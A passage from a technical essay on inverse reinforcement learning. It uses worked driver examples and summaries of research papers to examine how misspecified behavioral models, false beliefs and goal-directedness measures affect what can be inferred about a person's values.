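| Wind, weight −2 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| Coast and wind, weight −½ each | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Wind, weight −1 (her real reward) | 1.38 | 0.72 |

A modeler who chose between the first two models by their log loss at home would choose the wrong one.

Steinhardt and Evans warned of such cases in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In their example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but small errors in it can bring its accuracy below 99%. The first model can also have the lower log loss. Its total loss is 8.1 bits if it gives the boring task a probability of 99% each day, while the second model's is 8.9 bits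 if it gives what the person does a probability of 94% each day.

They consider the objection that a model with the right goal should also predict how the person goes about the task, and so do better on log loss. They reply that this hasn't always happened. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as a plain sequence. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the mistake about boring tasks does show up, because the first model predicts that the person will ignore the shortcut.

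### Which errors the MCE model tolerates

Skalse and Abate ask which errors in a behavioral model are harmless, meaning that with unlimited data, the recovered reward always ranks policies in the same order as the agent's real reward. They prove that the only harmless error in the MCE model is a wrong assumption about how random the agent is.

Of the three changes to a reward that preserve the ranking, potential shaping and S′-redistribution don't change the MCE policy, and multiplying by a positive constant only makes it more or less random. So if the MCE model always recovers the right ranking for some kind of agent, that agent must follow an MCE policy, perhaps with a different degree of randomness. For example, if a driver is twice as random as the modeler assumes, her real weight on the coast might be −2 and the recovered weight −1, but both rank her routes in the same order.

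The *Boltzmann-rational* model makes an action's probability depend on the value the action would have if the agent acted optimally afterward. If the modeler only needs to find the best policy, this model works for any agent who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The MCE model doesn't work for all such agents, because it can favor a worse action that leads to more choices. If the commuter from the first section valued local roads at only 0.1 bits, she would do best to take them from the start, but the MCE model would give her a 57% chance of taking the highway.

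None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate also write that restricting rewards to weighted sums of features changes their results very little. They thought at the time that with small errors in the discount factor or dynamics, the recovered reward would presumably lead to similar policies.

Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), shows that this isn't guaranteed. They measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing any differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and rewards at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. They prove that for any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, there are some rewards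 for which the recovered reward is at least about 0.5 from the real one.

In an invented example, a driver can speed now and pay a fine at the next step. The fine reduces her reward by 200 bits, and her discount factor is 0.91, so she counts it as a loss of 182. She values speeding at 183, a net gain of 1 bit, and speeds two times out of three. A modeler who knows the size of the fine but assumes a discount factor of 0.90 counts it as a loss of 180 and infers that she values speeding at 181. With her real discount factor, that value makes speeding a net loss of 1 bit. An error of 0.01 reverses the ranking because her choice depends on a small difference between two large numbers.

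Small errors in the policy can have the same effect. If a driver's weight on the coast is 0.01 bits per kilometer, she takes the three routes with probabilities of 33.1%, 33.3% and 33.6%. If it is −0.01, the first and last probabilities are swapped. The two policies differ by less than half a percentage point, but their rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioral model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has pairs like this.

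A mistake about a driver with a weight of 0.01 could still do harm, because she may care a lot but choose very erratically. The modeler doesn't know how random she is, so can't distinguish her from a driver who hardly cares. There is still some reason for optimism, because these are worst-case results, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to make a model count as fragile. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model could fail their test and still recover most rewards well. They suggest studying how likely large errors are when rewards come from a known distribution.

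### When a more accurate model helps

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in a model of a person by its divergence from the person's real policy, which is the model's extra log loss, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the recovered weights and the real ones.

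Their first theorem is still discouraging. When actions vary continuously, a model can be almost perfect by their measure and still lead to a very large error in the reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward determines which end she prefers. The modeler sees her pick 1 and infers that she prefers high numbers. In fact she prefers low ones, but she greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers next to 1. The range is so narrow that her quirk hardly affects the model's log loss. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded action. (Their theorem says that the squared error can exceed half the largest possible squared error. This fails if the recovered value is in the middle of its range, but their construction always allows an error of at least half the range.)

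The second theorem limits the error under two assumptions. The first is that only one set of weights fits the data best under the person's real policy. The second, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward by at least some amount c as the weights change, both for the real person and for the model. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the divergence.

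With unlimited data, there is a shorter proof that needs the second assumption only for the model. Let L(θ) be the model's expected log loss on the person's behavior when its weights are θ. Let θ* be her real weights and θ̂ the fitted ones, which make L smallest. Since L curves upward by at least c,

(c/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̂) ≤ D(θ*)

where D(θ*) is the model's extra loss, compared with a forecaster who knows her policy, when the model uses her real weights.

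The modeler can't calculate D(θ*) without knowing what the person wants. The modeler can measure the loss at the fitted weights, but that loss can be as low as possible even when D(θ*) is large. For the driver who held her map upside down, the fitted forecast was perfect, but the model would have lost 0.86 bits more with her real weight of +1 than with the recovered weight of −1. For weights between −1 and 1, the theorem allows an error of up to 2.16 in the recovered weight, and the actual error is 2.

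The coast and wind example works the same way. The driver's real weight on the coast is 0, but with that weight the model gives each route equal odds, and its log loss is 1.585 bits. Changing the weight to −1 lowers the loss to 1.379 bits, so fitting improves the forecast while making the estimate of her values worse. To make the theorem useful, the modeler has to improve how the model turns a given reward into behavior, in this case by adding wind.

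Hong and colleagues also tested how the error in the reward changes as the error in the model grows. In simulated mazes, an agent walked toward a goal of unknown value, with a 30% chance of moving in a direction it hadn't chosen. Some agents underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. The error in the recovered value grew steadily with the model's divergence. In *Lunar Lander*, a video game about landing a spacecraft, they found the same pattern for agents that misjudged the engines' power and for agents still learning to play.

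They then recorded 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a landing pad off to one side. A modeler who assumed near-optimal play would misjudge where they were trying to land. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then mixed its policy into a model of near-optimal play in increasing proportions. As the model came closer to how the players behaved, the error in the inferred pad position fell.

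This is good evidence that small modeling errors don't always cause large errors in the reward. But the researchers knew where the pad was when they recorded each flight, so they could learn how people fly toward a known target. Someone trying to find out what people want usually has no records of behavior with a known goal. The theory alone also gives little reassurance. Their formula limits the divergence for an agent with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics to a multiple of the error in those beliefs. In their mazes, with five actions, a goal worth 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, that multiple is 75,000.

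The two papers also disagree less than they seem to. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same by Hong and colleagues' measure, but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' measure for this reason, and also question the two assumptions. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple maze that violates the second assumption, where going up is the best choice when the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between.

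### Predicting people who are teaching

Even a model that predicts behavior better when given the real reward can be worse for inferring that reward. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study people who know that a robot is learning from them. A *literal* person does what earns the most reward, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that show the robot what the reward is. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

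Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of colored tiles. Each of three colors was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible rewards. In half the conditions, called literal, participants were paid only for their own points. In the other half, they also earned a bonus for the points of a learner who would watch their moves. Milli and Dragan then had a robot infer which colors were safe, using either a literal or a pedagogic model of people.

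When people weren't trying to teach, the pedagogic model did worst. More surprisingly, even when they were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal model, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet it was a leading model in cognitive science, was fitted to these data, and had relatively high predictive accuracy. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differ in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic model more than the literal one. But estimating how pedagogic each person was made no difference to the robot's inferences.

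The grass example shows how this is possible. Suppose walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. People always stay on the pavement when it is forbidden, and do so 10% of the time when it is allowed. For the allowed case, the literal model predicts 50% instead of 10%, and a strongly pedagogic model predicts 0.3%. The table gives average losses in bits.

| Model | Predicting the path, given the rule | Inferring the rule from the path |
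|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Pedagogic | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The pedagogic model predicts the path better but is worse at inferring the rule. When someone stays on the pavement although the grass is allowed, a robot using this model is almost certain that the grass is forbidden. By Bayes' rule, the loss in the last column is the robot's initial uncertainty of 1 bit, plus the loss in predicting the path given the rule, minus the loss in predicting the path without it. The pedagogic model reduces the loss given the rule by 0.08 bits and the loss without it by 0.13 bits, so the loss in the last column rises by about 0.05 bits.

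### Options the person didn't have

A modeler can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

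The same mistake can reverse the sign of an MCE weight. Suppose the driver dislikes the coast, with a weight of −1, but the inland route is closed and the modeler doesn't know. She takes the 1 km route two times out of three and the 2 km route otherwise, so she averages 4/3 km of coast. Equal odds on all three routes would average 1 km, so the fit gives the coast a weight of +0.75. The forecast still has its guaranteed expected loss, 1.46 bits. In this case, a modeler who noticed that the driver never goes inland and removed that route would both lower the loss to 0.92 bits and recover the weight of −1.

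Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mistake, with 24 cases of each, and measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on what it inferred. In the worst kind, the best option wasn't available to the person, and the robot's list of options and the person's each included some that the other lacked. The average loss was 2.06, and in one case it was 24.7. When the robot's list instead contained all the person's options and some extra ones, including the best, the average loss was 0.23. The largest losses arose when the person chose the worst option on the robot's list, because the robot then inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

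Some mistakes did no harm on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other, the gains and losses cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options because that makes the worst kind of mistake less likely, but the closed inland route shows that a longer list isn't always safe.

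### False beliefs

An agent's mistaken beliefs don't affect the forecast's guarantee, but they can change the recovered reward completely. Suppose several drivers on the motorway from earlier sections all have a real weight of −1 on delay and are soft-optimal given their beliefs, but disagree about how often the motorway jams. A modeler who knows the real odds assumes the drivers do too.

| Driver's belief about the chance of a jam | Takes the motorway | Recovered weight on delay | Forecast's expected loss (bits) |
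|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30.7% | −2.14 | 1.05 |
| 50% (correct) | 46.4% | −1.00 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 62.8% | −0.14 | 1.27 |
| 0% | 66.7% | +0.04 | 1.27 |

The driver who expects jams nine times in ten appears to mind delay twice as much as she actually does, and the one who never expects a jam appears to enjoy delay slightly. In everyday examples from Steinhardt and Evans, someone who walks to a café that has already closed may appear to have wanted a walk, and someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects.

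A more detailed model can predict the first driver perfectly. If the modeler estimates her belief as well as her weight, her behavior in jams gives a weight of −1, and her choice at home then gives a belief of 90%. But a model in which she knows the real odds and dislikes using the motorway, by 0.97 bits per trip, predicts her just as well. The two models have different implications for how to help her. Telling her the real odds would raise her use of the motorway from 30.7% to 46.4% if she is mistaken about jams, but would change nothing if she dislikes the motorway.

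### Procrastination and addiction

A more realistic account of human biases can improve the estimate a lot. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last. After she had waited six days, a model that assumed she was soft-optimal assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it, the model's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could fit her behavior only by treating it as very random. A second model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

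The problem in their last example, a long-term smoker called Bob, is harder to fix with a better model of behavior. Bob would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he will relapse whatever happens. The theory that he values smoking therefore accurately predicts his behavior in many hypothetical situations as well as real ones. Steinhardt and Evans argue that the theory could still be false, and that an assistant who cared about Bob wouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. They conclude that predicting what people do is "neither necessary nor sufficient for learning human values". Someone who defines a person's values as the reward that best predicts their choices would disagree about Bob, so the example depends on a concept of value that can't be derived from log loss.

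## Which added premises would let the reward stand for the agent's values?

Anyone who thinks that Bob doesn't really value smoking, or who wants to read a recovered weight as what the driver cares about, needs an account of value that goes beyond the reward that best predicts the person's choices. That account could come from a premise about how the person chooses, what having a goal means, or which choices are mistakes. Alternatively, the modeler can accept not knowing the person's reward and ask how to act well anyway.

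### If the driver really is soft-optimal

If the driver chooses soft-optimally, her real reward is at least in the feasible set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan and colleagues give economists' reason for thinking people might choose this way.

In the economist John Rust's *dynamic discrete choice* model, the driver always takes the best option. Each option's reward has a fixed part, r(s, a), and a random shock that she can see but the modeler can't, such as an errand or a sudden wish to see the water. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, so that a shock is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). An option's total value, Q(s, a) plus its shock, is then at most x with probability exp(−e^(Q(s, a) − x)). The best option is worth at most x only if every option is, so we multiply these probabilities:

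P(best ≤ x) = Πₐ exp(−e^(Q(s, a) − x)) = exp(−e^(V(s) − x)), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The best option's value is therefore distributed like that of a single option worth V(s), which is the softened maximum of the MCE recursion. Differentiating the product gives one term for each option that could be the best. Option a's share of the total is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the MCE policy. Because the shocks are new at every step, the future enters Q only through the average of V(s′). (Gumbel shocks average about 0.58, so the modeler subtracts this constant.)

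The derivation needs these particular shocks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats random-utility models as an alternative to soft-optimal choice, and the two do give different probabilities when the shocks are, for example, normally distributed. Independence is also doubtful when options are similar. If the modeler lists road B's two lanes as separate actions, each lane gets its own independent shock, but whatever makes the driver want road B today probably applies to both.

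*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also mentions a justification from Ortega and Braun (2013), in which an agent must use energy to find out which option is best. We can write the agent's objective as reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy that requires no thought. The agents that Hao and colleagues study have an objective of this form, where the penalty is the divergence from the default.

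The two accounts can give different forecasts. Under the MCE model, the commuter had a 59% chance of taking the highway even when local roads carried no weight. This makes sense if her choices are subject to random shocks, because a jam gives her a further choice and so another chance of a good shock. But if deliberation takes effort and the default is equal odds, V(s) is the log of the average of exp Q instead of the sum. An extra option then has no value in itself, and the forecast is 50%. For the motorway driver with a weight of −1, the chance of taking the motorway falls from 46.4% to 38.0%.

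Even a modeler who has recovered the motorway driver's weight on delay needs to know the source of the randomness to decide whether to overrule her. Suppose the MCE model is right about her policy and that weight, and a navigation program always sends her down the side road. If her choices vary because of shocks, choosing for herself is worth V(start), or −0.1 bits per trip, while the side road is worth only −1 on average, so the program leaves her 0.9 bits per trip worse off. If her choices vary because of slips, the program makes her better off by cutting her average delay from 1.309 to 1.

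Researchers can't refute the premise with records from one setting, because some reward will always fit those records. To test it, they need people whose goal they already know, like the *Lunar Lander* players, who often failed to allow for gravity.

*Human irrationality* (2021) uses simulated agents in random environments and a driving task to measure the harm from wrongly assuming soft-optimality. Inferring rewards without knowing the agent's kind of irrationality did far worse than using the correct model. In many cases, knowing the right kind but getting its strength wrong was still much better than assuming soft-optimality. These simulations don't show how often people depart from soft-optimality.

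In the motorway example, too, a myopic driver, who considers only the immediate delay, behaves just like the driver who never expected a jam, so the standard fit again gives a weight of +0.04 on delay instead of −1. A modeler who knows she is myopic but assumes a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0 recovers about −1.27.

### Goals as whatever predicts behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a more direct link between prediction and goals. He argues that we are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does, an approach he calls the *intentional stance*. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), by adapting the MCE model:

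MEG(U) = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log₂ π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log₂ (1/k) ) ]

Here U is a proposed utility function, π_β is the soft-optimal policy for the reward β·U, and k is the number of available actions. The average is over the agent's actual behavior. MEG is therefore how many fewer bits of log loss the best forecast based on U has than a forecast that gives every action equal odds. Varying β lets U describe agents of any competence and makes the score independent of the scale of U.

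"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that can smell whether cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best forecast assigns an 80% probability to the mouse going toward the cheese and has an expected loss of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of equal odds. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for cheese. If the mouse always went toward the cheese, its MEG would be 1 bit.

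In the coast road example, MEG for kilometers of coast is 1.585 − 1.379 = 0.206 bits, which is the bettor's expected growth per trip. This value is the same for every driver in Γ because the forecast is an equalizer.

On this view, having a goal consists of being predictable in this way, so the gap between a predictive reward and a goal mostly disappears. It also fits ordinary practice, because we usually infer what other people want from what they do. But it gives no way to choose between rewards that predict equally well. The four motorway rewards, from the delay reward to the jam-loving one, all score 0.023 bits. U and −U also always get the same score, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could be made negative for an agent that does worse than chance under U. With that change, however, the driver who holds her map upside down would count as having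 the goal of avoiding the coast.

Watching the agent in more places helps, but only if β stays the same. For the driver who dislikes wind, the table gives MEG in bits per trip before and after her move.

| Proposed utility | At home | In the new town | Both, equally weighted, with one β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.206 | 0.278 | 0.242 |
| Coast | 0.206 | 0.278 | 0.006 |

Within each town, coast scores as well as wind, because β can change sign when she moves. With a single β for both towns, coast explains almost nothing. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing an agent's environment might similarly distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave the idea to future work. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments in designed environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under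 the strong assumptions that the observer sees everything relevant and the agent is an optimal maximizer that generalizes perfectly to new environments.

MEG can also rank a wrong goal above the right one. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal region of one to four squares while avoiding a cliff. As the region grew, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies could earn a high reward. Using a neural network to search for the best-scoring utility function gave higher scores, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. By MEG, a utility function that rewarded only those squares seemed to describe the agent's goal better than the reward for which its policy was optimal.

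Means can also look like ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the agent is at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the outcome. If a courier's choice of road affects her bonus only through her arrival time, her goal-directedness score for arrival time is at least as high as her score for money, even if she cares only about the money. Someone deciding what to give her would want to know which of the two she cares about.

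### Asking her, and deciding what counts as a mistake

Other kinds of evidence can shrink the feasible set without redefining goals. Suppose the modeler asks the motorway driver whether she prefers a morning on the side road or one in which she meets a jam and leaves it, and she says the side road. Her answer rules out the jam-loving reward, under which the jam morning is 0.5 bits better, but not the other three rewards. It also narrows the forecast for a motorway that jams every morning from anything between 0 and 100% to below 60%.

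*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats every such statement as a constraint on the reward. The evidence can be a demonstration, a comparison of two trips, or the driver's opinion of how two other people drive. Each piece of evidence is compatible with a set of rewards, and the modeler keeps only the rewards that are in every set.

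Ratings can supply the known rewards that the methods of van der Laan and colleagues need. The researchers suggest using a separate record of outcomes, such as how patients in each condition fared under the usual care. For the driver, her average rating at home and her average rating in jams would be enough, without a record of which option she took each time. Averages of −0.536 at home and −3.333 in jams, combined with her choice probabilities, recover the delay reward exactly. But the ratings have to be on the same scale as the reward, and her rating of an hour in a jam has to reflect how bad it was for her.

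Statements are behavior too, so interpreting them requires a behavioral model. Modelers often assume that a person prefers the first of two trips with probability

exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the trips' total rewards. This is soft-optimality again, applied to answers instead of roads. The assumption may still be safer here. The driver with the upside-down map would answer a question about the coast correctly, even though no record of her trips reveals that she likes it. Bob's answers about smoking could be distorted by the same denial that keeps him smoking.

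A *normative assumption* about which choices are mistakes settles such cases. For the driver with the map, the modeler could assume that she means to take the route opposite to the one she takes. The weight on the coast then changes from −1 to +1, but the forecast stays the same, so log loss can't provide evidence for or against the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people already share many assumptions of this kind, which is the best argument for using them.

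However, the assumption can bring the modeler's own values into the reward. A modeler who disapproves of smoking will find it easy to classify Bob's smoking as a mistake. The modeler can sometimes check by showing the person what happened. If the driver sees the map the right way up and says she meant to go to the coast, the modeler has evidence that she made a mistake by her own standards. Bob, however, might not agree that his smoking is a mistake.

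*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* doubts that a list of biases is enough. It calls for models of the reasons people act on, including concepts such as "reckless" that both describe and evaluate. A driver who avoids a road because taking it would be reckless is doing more than assigning it a low reward.

### Minimax over rewards

If several rewards remain after all this, the modeler can choose an action that does tolerably well under each of them. This keeps the minimax idea but changes the game. Lazzati and Metelli define the robust choice as

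x* = the x that minimizes max over r in R of L(r, x)

where R is the feasible set and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if the true reward is r. The choice x can be a policy, an estimate, or a reward. The worst-case loss of x* measures how uninformative the evidence is for the purpose at hand.

Suppose the motorway now jams every morning and a program has to choose the driver's route. The modeler considers the rewards in the feasible set that lie between the delay reward and the jam-loving one. Under the delay reward, the side road is 2 bits better than a jam that she leaves, and under the jam-loving reward it is 0.5 bits worse. The table gives the loss in bits compared with the best policy for each reward.

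| Program's policy | Loss under the delay reward | Loss under the jam-loving reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the side road | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always the motorway, leaving the jam | 2 | 0 |
| Side road 80% of the time, otherwise the motorway | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last policy is the robust choice. Like the MCE forecast, it makes the losses at the two ends equal. Lazzati and Metelli recommend an equal mix in a similar example with two rewards, but that mix is best only when the two possible losses are the same size. If she has already said that she prefers the side road to a jam she leaves, always taking the side road has a worst-case loss of zero.

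Lazzati and Metelli demonstrate the method on a simulated person, Alice, who places different values on three objects along a road. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Their algorithm finds that answers from −0.62 to 1.02 fit six pieces of evidence, and it reports the midpoint, 0.20. The error can't exceed half the range, or 0.82, whereas a modeler who picked an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could be wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show which way of steering Alice prefers.

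In the prediction game, Nature picks the driver's behavior, and the forecaster loses by giving it a low probability. In the game over rewards, her behavior is already known, and the adversary picks the reward behind it. More records of her trips eventually determine what Nature must pick, but they don't narrow the adversary's choice of rewards. The prediction guarantee holds even for drivers who misread maps or choose at random. The guarantee over rewards holds only if her reward is in the feasible set, so it depends on the behavioral model, but it limits how badly off she could be, which log loss doesn't measure.

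The two games share a solution as long as the environment stays the same and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Lazzati and Metelli point out that Abbeel and Ng's method already fits their framework, with an adversary who picks the weights. The MCE policy has zero loss in that game because it matches the driver's feature averages.

A new environment gives the adversary more power. Unless the modeler limits the size of the rewards, the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy, because the driver might like or dislike jams to any degree. The modeler has to choose this limit without help from the records.

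### The average reward

Planning for the worst reward may be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead minimize the average loss over the feasible set. Under a reward r, a policy's loss is the best attainable total minus the policy's own total. The best attainable total doesn't depend on the policy, and the policy's own total is linear in r. So the optimal policy for the average reward, or *centroid*, has the smallest average loss.

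The centroid depends on how the modeler weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more probable than others before the modeler has seen any behavior. They instead limit the size of the values V and of each action's advantage over V, which gives every policy the same weight.

Every reward in the feasible set has the form log π(a | s) + v(s) − E[v(s′)]. The numbers v(s) now range equally far above and below zero, so the v terms average to zero and the centroid is log π(a | s), the log-policy reward. On the motorway that always jams, a program that maximizes this reward takes the side road, as it would under the delay reward. That choice isn't evidence that she dislikes jams, because the average gives equal weight to rewards under which she likes them. Lazzati and Metelli use their distribution as a mathematical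 tool for a modeler with no other information, and don't claim that the agent's reward comes from it.

They also report that earlier researchers found this reward could fail in new environments. In their own simulations, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid, and the arrow actions are reversed in the new environment. Programs that plan with the centroids tend to repeat the expert's actions there, but an expert who went right to reach something would probably want to press the left arrow instead.

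### The reward as a code

A modeler can also add no premise and treat the reward only as a useful code for behavior, a position called *instrumentalism* about rewards. The taxi model's 22 weights replace a huge table of turn probabilities, and they would be useful even if no driver had anything like them in mind. When a predictor without a reward does better, as Centaur did on many psychology tasks, an instrumentalist can switch to it without revising any belief about what people want.

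In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly argue that measures such as MEG show only how well a formal model fits a system, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse goes for the cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the modeler chooses which of these to use as U. They also imagine a maze where every path leads into a black hole. Random wandering then does as well as deliberate pursuit, so whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on the formal model. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this when they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

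Instrumentalism is compatible with every result about prediction, but it gives no reason to maximize the recovered reward on someone's behalf. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to forecast taxi routes. But justifying a navigation program that overrules the driver requires a claim about what is good for her, which a code for compressing her past trips doesn't provide.

Instrumentalists also have to explain why some codes still predict behavior in new settings. The weight on wind predicted the driver's choices in a new town with different roads, while the weight on the coast failed there. The obvious explanation is that she dislikes wind. An instrumentalist can reply that "she dislikes wind" is just our name for a code that works in both towns. *Math for AI safety* (2026) finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for describing and predicting AI agents, but adds that we still lack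 the precise definitions of goals and beliefs needed to measure them.
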